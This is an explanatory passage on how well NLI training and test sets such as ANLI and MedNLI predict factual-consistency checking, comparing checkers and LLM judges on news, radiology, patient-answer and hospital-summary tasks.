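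Training on ANLI also generalized better than training on several older kinds of synthetic data. A method called Falsesum, for example, creates inconsistent summaries by replacing phrases in human-written ones. In this experiment, all its examples came from CNN and Daily Mail articles. T5-11B trained on them scored 87.2 on test sets from the same two outlets, compared with 81.1 when trained on ANLI. On summaries of BBC articles, it scored only 69.7, compared with 85.0 for ANLI. Adding ANLI to the Falsesum data raised the BBC score to 75.4, still well below ANLI alone. TrueTeacher's synthetic data was the only kind that beat ANLI on both the CNN and Daily Mail test sets and the BBC ones.

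Hosseini and colleagues also trained T5-11B on TrueTeacher's data. The model averaged 88.1 across all 11 datasets, 2.3 points higher than when it was trained on GNLI. By 2024, ANLI was no longer the best single source of training data for consistency checkers, though it remained a useful supplement.

### Averages from different papers

These papers report several different averages for what is nominally the same checker, T5-11B trained on ANLI:

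| Model trained by | Datasets in the average | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Honovich and colleagues | Nine, without FEVER and VitaminC | 81.5 |
| Honovich and colleagues | Five sets of news summaries | 82.7 |
| Honovich and colleagues | All 11 | 83.1 |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Five sets of news summaries | 82.0 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Five sets of news summaries | 81.4 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | All 11 | 83.0 |

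The first three figures come from one model and differ by 1.6 points only because of the choice of datasets. Retraining the model changed its average on the news summaries by up to 1.3 points. TrueTeacher's 87.8 is an average over five datasets and GNLI's 85.8 is an average over 11, so they aren't directly comparable. The fair comparison is the one by Hosseini and colleagues, who tested both models on the same datasets.

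Comparisons are even less reliable when studies use different measures. A checker that gives every consistent text a score of 0.4 and every inconsistent one 0.2 has a ROC AUC of 100, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 50. An ANLI-trained checker can therefore score well in *TRUE*, which reports ROC AUC, and poorly in a study that uses a fixed threshold.

### Specialized checkers

In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang and colleagues combined ten datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that consists mostly of sentences by recent language models and is scored by balanced accuracy. They trained Flan-T5-Large, a version of T5-Large already trained to follow instructions, on ANLI and their own data.

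Their data addresses a weakness of NLI datasets, which seldom require a model to check several facts against several sentences. One method of generating it splits a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support it only when read together, and then it writes a document that includes all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence of a pair usually produces a document that no longer supports the claim. The other method has GPT-4 summarize parts of real news articles, then removes one source sentence at a time to see which facts lose their support. Each method produced about 7,000 examples.

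| Checker | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, all of ANLI | 61.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large, 21,000 ANLI examples | 59.9 |
| SummaC | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5-Large, 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones) | 74.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 74.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 |

Tang and colleagues chose 21,000 ANLI examples from the cases that fooled ANLI's target models. Adding 14,000 synthetic examples raised the score by 14.8 points, while adding the other 142,000 ANLI examples raised it by 1.5. They also found that adding more of ANLI to the mixture of selected and synthetic examples did not help.

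A poor threshold explains much of the ANLI-trained model's low score. When Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset instead of keeping it at 0.5, the score of the model trained on 21,000 ANLI examples rose from 59.9 to 69.1, while MiniCheck's rose only from 74.7 to 75.1. The synthetic data's advantage shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0. After training on ANLI, the model ranked sentences fairly well, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff between supported and unsupported ones. Users need labelled examples of their own to correct this.

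MiniCheck doesn't show how much its ANLI examples contributed, because Tang and colleagues did not report the benchmark score of a Flan-T5 model trained only on the synthetic data. Another version, AlignScore trained on the 14,000 synthetic examples without further ANLI data, scored 72.7.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no NLI training set because its prompt can define the task. In 2024, the main argument for a specialized checker was its lower cost. Checking the 13,000 examples in LLM-AggreFact cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck, and their accuracy was nearly the same.

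LLM judges now also score answers for public leaderboards. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, in which models answer requests using only a document of up to 32,000 tokens. It has 860 public and 859 private examples. The scores measure how well models write supported answers, so a high rank does not show that a model is a good checker.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with human ratings of 320 answers. People had rated 252 answers as fully supported and the other 68 as not fully supported. The counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall, using the better-scoring prompt for each model.

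| Judge | Supported answers accepted (of 252) | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 249 | 10 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 71.6 | 65.2 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy of the three because it marks nearly every answer as supported, and most of them are. Cheng and colleagues instead chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges based on macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported answers equal weight. The leaderboard averages the two judges' verdicts, partly because models tend to favour their own writing.

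GPT-5 missed about a third of the unsupported answers and rejected more than a quarter of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy works out to 70, below GPT-4's 75.3 on LLM-AggreFact. GPT-5 isn't necessarily the worse judge, because Cheng and colleagues' judges had to assess a long answer as a whole and fail it for a single unsupported claim, while LLM-AggreFact mostly tests one sentence at a time. The judges in their study were models from 2025, so the results don't show how well the strongest judges of late 2026 perform.

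### Whether an ANLI score predicts good checking

Hosseini and colleagues provide direct evidence on this question because they tested models trained on each training set on both ANLI and *TRUE*. They trained separate versions of each model for the two tests, with three labels for ANLI and two for *TRUE*.

| Model | Training data | ANLI accuracy | *TRUE*, average ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | ANLI | 48.3 | 51.8 |
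| T5-Small | GNLI | 33.0 | 72.1 |
| T5-Large | ANLI | 63.6 | 81.5 |
| T5-Large | GNLI | 45.7 | 84.7 |
| T5-11B | ANLI | 73.4 | 83.0 |
| T5-11B | GNLI | 57.9 | 85.8 |

At every size, the model with the much higher ANLI score was worse at checking consistency. The higher-scoring T5-Small model could barely distinguish consistent texts from inconsistent ones.

Larger models did better on both tests, so the two scores are still correlated, at about 0.56 across all 12 combinations of model size and single training dataset. ANLI scores partly reflect a model's general ability, but they also reflect how much it was trained on examples like ANLI's, and that training transfers poorly to consistency checking.

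In *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, Agarwal (2024) measured the ROC AUC of 12 checkers on ANLI and on many consistency datasets. The four checkers that compare words or rely on question answering, rather than inference, scored between 42 and 48 on ANLI, no better than guessing. They were also the weakest on dialogue summaries.

The table omits one of the other eight checkers because it lacks a dialogue result. "Cited answers" averages results on five datasets of claims checked against evidence, and "dialogue summaries" averages results on four datasets. "Pooled data" is a mixture of 11 datasets that Agarwal used for training, and ANLI was the second largest of them.

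| Checker | ANLI | Cited answers | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pooled data | 85.4 | 81.6 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large, pooled data | 83.4 | 80.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 80.0 | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| MiniCheck | 77.4 | 82.8 | 79.3 |
| Flan-T5-Base, pooled data | 75.4 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| AlignScore, base version | 74.1 | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 68.4 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

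Across these seven checkers, the rank correlation between ANLI and consistency checking is 0.75 for cited answers but only 0.07 for dialogue summaries. Seven checkers are too few for a precise estimate, but some rank very differently on the two tasks. Flan-T5-Large came second on ANLI and last on dialogue summaries, while MiniCheck came fourth on ANLI and first on both kinds of checking. ANLI can therefore identify methods that cannot do inference, but it is unreliable for choosing between capable checkers.

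Of the two Llama models, the one trained on Agarwal's pooled data scored 17 points higher on ANLI, 7 higher on cited answers and less than 1 higher on dialogue summaries. Both models averaged 73.2 on seven of the eight news-summary tests, but on the eighth, the model trained on the pooled data scored 47.4 and the other scored 89.9. Agarwal suggests that the training mixture needed more data from news summaries.

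## Whether MedNLI carries over to generated clinical text

Some researchers train an NLI model on MedNLI to check machine-written clinical text, while others use MedNLI to test a language model before relying on it as a judge of such text. Both groups assume that a model that does well on MedNLI's short pairs will also do well on longer and different clinical text.

### From medical histories to X-ray reports

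Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, tested this assumption most directly. They needed an NLI model to detect contradictions between a radiologist's reports and those their system generated from chest X-rays. They trained BERT on MedNLI and tested it on both MedNLI and RadNLI, their set of 480 sentence pairs from radiology reports. They then repeated the training on MedNLI plus about 6,000 radiology pairs labelled by a program. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs.

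| Training data | MedNLI | RadNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| MedNLI and 6,000 radiology pairs | 79.8 | 77.8 |

The MedNLI-trained model did 27.6 points worse on radiology reports, although both kinds of text came from the same Boston hospital. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably wasn't the main cause, because BERT had already been trained on unlabelled radiology reports from MIMIC-III. The extra pairs, fewer than half as many as MedNLI's, recovered most of the loss and lowered the model's MedNLI score by only about one point.

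The way Miura and colleagues chose the test pairs may exaggerate the drop. Most random pairs of sentences from X-ray reports are neutral, so they used another MedNLI-trained BERT model to select equal numbers of pairs that it labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. A medical expert and a language-processing expert then gave the pairs their real labels. If the selecting model wrongly labelled many neutral pairs as entailment or contradiction, a similar model would tend to make the same mistakes on the test.

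### Labelling radiology pairs by rule

To make the 6,000 training pairs, a program looked for words for body parts and findings ("entities") in each sentence and detected negation. It also used BERTScore, which compares the vectors a language model gives to words, to measure how similar the sentences were. Six rules then assigned the labels. The entailment rule and the contradiction rule supplied 2,000 pairs each, and the four neutral rules supplied 500 each.

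| Label | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Similar sentences, and the premise contains all the hypothesis's entities | "The heart is mildly enlarged." | "The heart appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged." |
| Neutral | Similar sentences, but the hypothesis adds an entity | "There is no pulmonary edema or definite consolidation." | "There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pulmonary edema." |
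| Neutral | Same entities, opposite locations | "Moreover, a small left pleural effusion has newly occurred." | "Small right pleural effusion has worsened." |
| Neutral | Different entities of the same types | "There is minimal bilateral lower lobe atelectasis." | "The cardiac silhouette is moderately enlarged." |
| Neutral | Same entities, but different descriptions, such as "normal" and "unchanged" | "Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette." | "Cardiomediastinal silhouette is unchanged." |
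| Contradiction | Overlapping entities, with one sentence negated | "There are also small bilateral pleural effusions." | "No pleural effusions." |

A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung, and atelectasis is the partial collapse of one.

The rules are rough. Under a strict reading, the entailment example is wrong, because a mildly enlarged heart isn't necessarily moderately enlarged and "again" implies an earlier scan. The rules also create an artifact that lets a model recognise contradictions just by detecting a negation in only one sentence, since in entailed and neutral pairs either both sentences are negated or neither is.

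The gain on RadNLI is still real because people labelled the test pairs. The model learned from the rules to make distinctions that matter in X-ray reports, such as left versus right, or "unchanged" versus "normal", since a heart described as unchanged may still be enlarged.

### An NLI model in the reward

Miura and colleagues used the improved NLI model in a reward for training the report writer. They began with a simpler reward that compares the set of entities G in the generated report with the set R in the radiologist's report on the same images:

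precision = (1/|G|) Σ match(e, R), summed over the entities e in G

recall = (1/|R|) Σ match(e, G), summed over the entities e in R

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here match is 1 if the entity appears in the other report and 0 if it doesn't. This reward does not account for negation. One generated report stated that a left-sided pleural effusion had grown to a moderate size, but the radiologist had written "There is no left pleural effusion." The two reports shared the entities "pleural" and "effusion", so the false statement received a reward of 33.3 out of 100.

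The second reward adds the NLI model. For each entity, it takes the sentence containing the entity as the hypothesis and the most similar sentence in the other report as the premise. The value of match is then:

- 1 if the entity appears in the other report and the NLI label is not contradiction
- 1 if the NLI label is entailment, even if the entity does not appear in the other report
- 0 otherwise

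The two sentences about the effusion contradict each other, so "pleural" and "effusion" no longer count in the generated report's favor.

This is looser than the strict definition of factual consistency, because a neutral sentence still earns credit if the other report mentions the same entities. Since the NLI model learned to treat left and right effusions as neutral, a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side can still earn credit for "pleural" and "effusion". The reward also compares the generated report with another report rather than with its source, the X-ray images.

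The table shows results on 2,347 reports. A program called CheXbert identified which of five common findings each report stated, and the scores compare its results for the generated and original reports. R2Gen is an earlier system.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 41.2 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| New system, ordinary training | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| With a BERTScore reward | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
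| With BERTScore and entity rewards | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| With BERTScore and NLI-based rewards | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

The final system's F1 is 22.1 points higher than R2Gen's, but the NLI model contributed little to that gain. The new system's design added about ten points, and the BERTScore reward added about ten more. The entity reward added 1.8 points, and adding NLI to that reward left F1 unchanged.

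NLI changed the kinds of errors the system made. Precision was 4.0 points higher than with the entity reward and recall was 8.1 points lower, so the system reported fewer false findings but missed more real ones. Miura and colleagues had added NLI to stop the system from reporting too much disease, and in this respect it worked. A second collection of X-rays showed the same trade-off.

Two radiologists compared 100 pairs of reports from R2Gen and a version of the new system trained with only the BERTScore reward. They preferred the new system in 36.5% of their judgments and R2Gen in 12.0%, and found no difference in the rest. No radiologist judged the effect of the NLI-based reward.

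A later system, described in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022), did better without NLI. It used a model trained on 500 reports in which radiologists had marked each finding as present, absent or uncertain. The reward compares entities together with these labels, so "effusion, present" does not match "effusion, absent". The best version also checks whether each entity is linked to another, for example a finding to a body part.

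Both systems had almost the same F1 before reinforcement learning (44.8 and 44.7), so their later scores are fairly comparable. Delbrouck and colleagues' best version reached 62.2, compared with 56.7 for the system trained with the NLI-based reward. It also scored higher on the NLI-based measure, 43.3 against 37.9, although it wasn't trained on that measure. Chest X-ray reports mention a limited range of findings, so a program can label the important ones directly. That would be harder for a discharge summary, which can cover any illness and treatment.

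### Scoring long answers to patients

A MedNLI-trained model can also score medical advice. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, trained language models to answer questions that patients commonly ask. Each question came with a list of "must-have" statements that an accurate answer needs and "nice-to-have" statements with useful extra information. Doctors had checked the statements for some questions, and GPT-4 had written most of the others. An NLI model then used the answer as the premise and each statement as the hypothesis to calculate:

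comprehensiveness = must-have statements entailed by the answer / all must-have statements

hallucination = statements contradicted by the answer / all statements

factuality = comprehensiveness − hallucination

The paper reports these as percentages, so factuality runs from −100 to 100.

Jeong and colleagues used BioBERT as the NLI model, mainly to avoid the cost of calling a commercial model. Their main text names only SNLI and MultiNLI as its training data, but the appendix also lists MedNLI. BioBERT was almost certainly trained on MedNLI, because it scored 85.5% on that benchmark, higher than any single model from 2019. GPT-3.5 scored 59.2%.

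For each question, the language model being trained wrote six answers. Each answer's score combined factuality with measures of similarity to a reference answer, and a threshold divided the answers into preferred and rejected. The model was then trained to make the preferred answers more likely, and the process repeated.

In one experiment, the factuality score of BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 38.2 to 86.5 over two rounds of this training. When factuality had no weight in the combined score, the factuality score stayed at about 33. The model had therefore learned to score higher on the NLI-based measure, which doesn't necessarily mean it became more accurate. FActScore, which uses GPT-3.5 to check single facts against reference texts, also rose during training, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

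The measure can miss omissions and garbled text, as some of the published answers show. One patient asked whether hydroxyzine was safe to take with the allergy drug Zyrtec. A model that had been through two rounds of training gave an answer that scored a perfect 100 for factuality, although it never mentioned Zyrtec and contained phrases such as "Hydrozyzime is used to treat sneeze". Another answer, which said the antidepressant Lexapro works through "increases in the level of shrill in the brain", scored 88.9.

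These scores are possible because the measure reverses the usual direction of a consistency check. It checks whether the answer supports each statement on a list. The measure doesn't penalize a false claim unless it contradicts a listed statement, and most questions have only about five. The premise is also a whole answer, often around 100 words long, rather than one sentence from a clinical note. Jeong and colleagues tested their NLI model on standard NLI datasets, which don't show how accurate it is on such answers.

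### Clinicians' judgments of hospital summaries

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) compared automatic measures with clinicians' judgments. They studied the "Brief Hospital Course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a patient's stay and why. A language model wrote 29 of these for patients with HIV, based on 703 notes. Six clinicians checked the conditions, drugs, procedures and actions mentioned in the 245 summary sentences.

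The clinicians found a mistake in 18% of these items. In 11% the details were wrong, in 4% the item did not appear in the notes, and in 3% the summary left out something important about it. For each sentence, Adams and colleagues calculated the share of items with a mistake, then measured how strongly each automatic score correlated with that share.

To test whether clinical training helped, they compared the ordinary version of SummaC with SciFive, a biomedical language model trained on MedNLI. SummaC's scores had a correlation of 0.453 with the clinicians' judgments, and SciFive's had 0.450. With 245 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the two are indistinguishable. The best general-purpose measure, BARTScore, reached 0.539. It measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the source.

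The comparison may understate MedNLI's value as training data. SciFive could give only three scores (1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction), while SummaC gave finely graded scores. They are also different models that combine evidence differently. A fair test would train the same model with and without MedNLI.

General-purpose measures tend to give high scores to summaries that copy from their source, and here copied sentences were often correct. When Adams and colleagues looked only at summaries with more rewording, measures adapted to clinical text began to do better than general ones. Modern language models reword a great deal, so clinical training might be more useful for judging their summaries than for judging these.

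A copied statement can also be wrong. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by discharge. Any NLI model would label the sentence as entailed by the earlier note. To catch the error, a checker has to identify which notes are out of date.

### How much of the record to read

MedNLI's premises average 20 tokens, while the source notes for each summary in the study by Adams and colleagues averaged about 11,700. They tested 42 versions of the automatic measures, using different amounts of source text for each summary sentence.

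| Source text for each summary sentence | Average number of sentences | Average correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set covering the summary sentence's words | 1.1 | 0.46 |
| Five sentences with the most similar wording | 5.0 | 0.43 |
| Section with the most similar wording | 13.2 | 0.40 |
| All sentences that share a medical concept | 15.3 | 0.36 |
| Whole record, shortened to fit the measure's limit | Up to 921 | 0.09 |

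The measures worked best with very short extracts, which closely resemble MedNLI's premises. For news, by contrast, Glover and colleagues found that a whole article worked about as well as selected sentences, though those articles were far shorter than a hospital record.

Adams and colleagues point out that the short extracts can make an outdated statement look correct. If a summary gives an old laboratory result, the best-matching sentence in the notes will be the one containing that result. Only the full sequence of results shows that the value later changed.

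### Testing judges on MedNLI and on real notes

Many newer systems judge factual consistency with a prompted language model instead of a specially trained NLI model, and MedNLI can be used to test that model. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on both MedNLI and pairs from real clinical notes, so readers can check how well a model's result on MedNLI predicts its result on the notes.

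They object that existing clinical NLI datasets are artificial, cover a single type of note or represent few hospitals. They call MedNLI artificial, though only its hypotheses are. Their example of a dataset with a single type of note is RadNLI, which consists of radiology reports.

FactEHR contains 2,168 notes from three hospital systems, including procedure notes (among them radiology reports), nursing notes, doctors' daily progress notes and discharge summaries. Four language models split each note into short factual statements. Pairing the statements with the original notes produced 987,266 premise–hypothesis pairs. Some pairs test whether a statement is accurate, with the whole note as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. The rest test whether the list of statements is complete, using the list as the premise and one sentence from the note as the hypothesis.

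If d is a note, S its sentences and C the list of statements, then:

fact precision = (1/|C|) Σ [d ⊨ c], summed over the statements c in C

fact recall = (1/|S|) Σ [C ⊨ s], summed over the sentences s in S

The brackets equal 1 if the first text entails the second and 0 if it doesn't. Fact precision is therefore a consistency score with the note as the source.

A second version of recall gives more weight to sentences that contain several facts and no weight to meaningless fragments. In procedure notes, 9% of the "sentences" the program found were just formatting characters. For GPT-4o's statements about procedure notes, weighting raised recall from 78.7% to 92.4%.

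Before choosing a model as the judge, Munnangi and colleagues tested five on MedNLI's test set and on 2,468 FactEHR pairs labelled by experts. The models only had to decide whether each hypothesis was entailed, so these MedNLI scores are not comparable with three-label scores. In the table, "accepted" is the percentage of entailed hypotheses that the model accepted, and "rejected" is the percentage of non-entailed hypotheses that it rejected. The "rejected" figures are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

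| Judge | MedNLI accuracy | MedNLI accepted | MedNLI rejected | FactEHR accuracy | FactEHR accepted | FactEHR rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 76 | 98 | 90.0 | 96 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 75 | 97 | 88.0 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7 | 68 | 98 | 89.0 | 97 | 70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.0 | 88 | 90 | 84.2 | 90 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2 | 87 | 77 | 55.2 | 45 | 82 |

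GPT-4o was about 90% accurate on both MedNLI and FactEHR, but it made nearly opposite errors on them. On MedNLI it rejected about a quarter of the entailed hypotheses and accepted very few of the others. On FactEHR it accepted nearly all the entailed hypotheses but also about a quarter of those the text didn't support. Testing it only on MedNLI would have suggested that it rarely accepts unsupported statements.

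Different labelling rules may explain GPT-4o's strictness on MedNLI. FactEHR's annotators accepted a statement only if all its information could come from the reference text. For example, they had to reject a statement that a CT scan showed a larger effusion if the text mentioned a scan but didn't specify CT. MedNLI's clinicians could use medical knowledge to fill such gaps. A judge that follows the stricter rule will reject some hypotheses that MedNLI labels as entailed.

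Llama 3 8B did far worse on FactEHR than on MedNLI. It scored 80.2% on MedNLI, well above the 67% it would have scored by rejecting every pair. On FactEHR it scored 55.2%, although about 72% of the pairs were entailed and it could have matched that figure by accepting them all. It often failed to recognise entailment when the text was long.

MedNLI also predicted the judges' ranking on FactEHR no better than general datasets did. Llama 3 70B scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on MedNLI, but Gemini was clearly more accurate on FactEHR. All five judges ranked in the same order on SNLI, which is based on photo captions, as on FactEHR. Five judges are too few to show that SNLI is the better predictor, and some of the differences are small. All five models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

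### Errors in the judge's favorite direction

Munnangi and colleagues chose GPT-4o to label all 987,266 pairs, which cost about $10,000. Clinical experts then labelled a random sample of 1,036 pairs, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 86.7%. GPT-4o correctly labelled 96.1% of the entailed hypotheses but only 64.7% of the others, so it wrongly marked roughly 110 of about 310 unsupported hypotheses as entailed.

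The experts also disagreed with each other at times, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 on the pairs that two of them labelled. Munnangi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for human judgment, but that depends on what it is used for. Its errors may not matter much when estimating how often a good system is right, but missing a third of unsupported statements is a serious weakness if the goal is to catch them in a patient's record.

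A lenient judge makes poor systems look better than they are. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3 8B had a fact precision of about 84% on procedure and nursing notes, but experts who reviewed its statements for 20 notes found only 45% correct. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the experts' sample was small and included other note types, but the gap is very large. GPT-4o's own statements scored 97% to 99% with the same judge, and the experts found all the ones they reviewed correct.

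The experts also found that only one of the 20 lists of statements was complete. In discharge summaries, the number of statements per sentence ranged from 0.60 to 1.55, depending on the model. If a checker first splits a generated summary into statements, the judge never evaluates the ones it leaves out.

### Checking summaries against the whole record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is a system that checks a hospital summary against all of a patient's notes. It splits the summary and the notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it searches the notes for relevant facts and gives them to a judge, along with the type and time of the notes they came from. The judge is a prompted Llama 3.1 70B, so the system needs no training on MedNLI. Its verdicts are "supported", "not supported" and "not addressed", which roughly correspond to entailment, contradiction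 and neutral.

In one machine-written summary, a patient was "intubated due to worsening septic shock". The notes recorded both the shock and the intubation, but according to them the patient was intubated for a procedure. VeriFact rejected the statement. Such errors differ from MedNLI's typical contradictions, in which a clinician wrote that a sick patient was healthy. Adams and colleagues also found that many errors came from joining two true details incorrectly, for example by linking a drug to the wrong purpose. An NLI model can learn to reject MedNLI's contradictions without learning to check whether details are connected correctly.

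To test VeriFact, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 patients. Doctors had written half of the summaries and a language model had written the rest. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest from this that VeriFact is better at the task than the average clinician.

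However, the first percentage compares the system with a label based on a majority vote, while the second compares individual clinicians with one another. If every disagreement was two against one, as with ANLI's verifiers, 88.5% agreement means that the clinicians split on about 17% of the statements. One clinician in three is outvoted on those, so the average clinician matches the majority about 94% of the time. That figure is somewhat too high to compare fairly with VeriFact's because each clinician's own vote helped decide the majority. The results therefore don't establish whether VeriFact or a typical clinician is more accurate.

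Clinicians also agreed least on possibly unsupported statements, which matter most when testing a checker. Among single-fact statements from the machine-written summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported", average agreement was 34.0%. A two-to-one split on every such statement would have given 33.3%, so the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a statement was wrong. High overall agreement mainly reflects agreement on supported statements, and even a large set of expert labels gives only a rough measure of how well a checker catches errors.

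## Where entailment and factual consistency differ

A model could label every pair in ANLI and MedNLI correctly and still be a poor consistency checker. Some statements count as entailed in NLI but fail a strict consistency check, and others are neutral in NLI but acceptable in a summary or conversation. Both datasets also contain a far larger share of unsupported statements than typical generated text.

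### Outside knowledge

The strict definition of consistency in *TRUE* rules out facts from outside the source, but in both ANLI and MedNLI, systems get credit for inferences that need such facts. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) points out that NLI researchers have given little guidance on how much background knowledge a system should use.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the research group at the company Augnito, includes a conversation in which the choice between entailment and factual consistency matters. A patient has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, and his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts him on a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but a language model's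 note on the conversation lists peptic ulcer disease.

Here is how four statements in that note fare under a strict check and under one that allows medical knowledge:

| Statement in the note | What the conversation contains | Source only | With medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes lisinopril | He takes Zestril | Unsupported | Supported, because Zestril is a brand of lisinopril |
| Any *H. pylori* treatment should avoid penicillin | Penicillin gave him a rash | Unsupported | Supported, because the standard treatment includes a penicillin |
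| He has peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen use and family history | Unsupported | Likely, but unconfirmed before the tests |
| He has a 15 pack-year smoking history | He smoked for about 15 years | Unsupported | Unsupported, because he never said how much he smoked |

The diagnosis is a reasonable working hypothesis, but the note presents it as settled. Even under MedNLI's rules, a careful clinician might label it "maybe true". The last statement is invented, and medical knowledge doesn't support it, since 15 pack-years is equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years.

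Augnito's researchers tested two versions of an LLM judge on notes from 100 conversations. The strict version flagged an average of 35.2% of the statements. The other, which accepted reasonable medical inferences and could look up drug names and medical terms, flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%, but they and the second judge may have flagged different statements, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed on individual statements. As evidence that the second judge still catches fabrications, the paper lists an invented family history of colorectal cancer and a false sulfonamide allergy, but neither appears in the printed note.

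The strict standard is right when readers will take the text as a report of what the source contains. A doctor who later finds "peptic ulcer disease" in the patient's history can't tell that a program inferred it. The looser standard suits a draft assessment that a clinician will review before signing, because an assessment is meant to interpret the findings, and a strict checker would flag many valid inferences as errors.

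Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had annotators check summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. Facts about the patient had to come from the doctor's account of the stay, but annotators could also rely on general medical knowledge. They accepted "Your WBC was low" when the record mentioned neutropenia, a shortage of one kind of white blood cell. They also accepted "Neurology evaluated your EEG" even if the record didn't name the specialty, but not "Neuro Epilepsy Service", because the name of a department is a specific fact.

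The boundary is still hard to draw. Under the rules, a summary written for a patient with a drug-coated stent can also state that they will receive two blood thinners, since this is standard treatment. But that patient's doctor might have decided otherwise because of a bleeding risk.

There is a good case for removing unsupported statements from training data even when they are true. Doctors' summaries often include facts that the doctors never recorded elsewhere, which a language model has no way to access. Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced such statements in 100 doctor-written summaries. Llama 2 averaged 2.60 unsupported or wrong statements per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned versions, although the test covered only 20 patients.

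One way to allow medical knowledge without losing track of it is to add approved general facts to the premise. If *K* is a list of such facts, the entailment score for a claim *c* becomes:

score = pₑ(D + K, c)

A reviewer can then see that the checker accepted "lisinopril" because *K* contains the brand name. Facts about the individual patient must still come from *D*.

### What a neutral label means

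The neutral label covers helpful explanations as well as invented facts, and a strict checker rejects both, so counts of neutral labels are hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (March 2026), for example, Hasan asked four language models 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. The models had written the questions from passages in World Health Organization reports and journal articles. An NLI model trained on MultiNLI then compared each of the 400 answers with the passage behind the question. It labelled 246 answers (61.5%) neutral, 131 (32.8%) contradiction and 23 (5.8%) entailment.

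Hasan attributes the many neutral labels to the models' hedged writing, but other explanations are plausible. The models seem to have answered without seeing the passages, so a correct answer could easily include facts not in the passage. Some answers may have been evasive or off topic, and the NLI model may have missed some entailments. Hasan reports no human check of the labels.

Even if every label is right, the share of answers that contain an error could be anywhere from 32.8%, if all the neutral answers are true, to 94.3%, if they all contain an error. Having experts check a random sample of 50 neutral answers would narrow this range a great deal.

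Which model looks best also depends on how neutral answers are treated. Each model gave 100 answers, and Hasan's average score ranges from 1, if all are contradictions, to 5, if all are entailed.

| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 62 | 38 | 2.24 |
| Gemini Pro | 22 | 35 | 43 | 2.58 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 2.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 74 | 25 | 2.52 |

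Gemini Pro has by far the most supported answers and also the most contradicted ones. Judging by the averages, a neutral answer earns 3 points, so a model could get a middling score by inventing things the passages never mention. Hasan also planned to have two language models judge the answers, but a file was missing and the scores in the reported run were synthetic, so they can't show which neutral answers were wrong.

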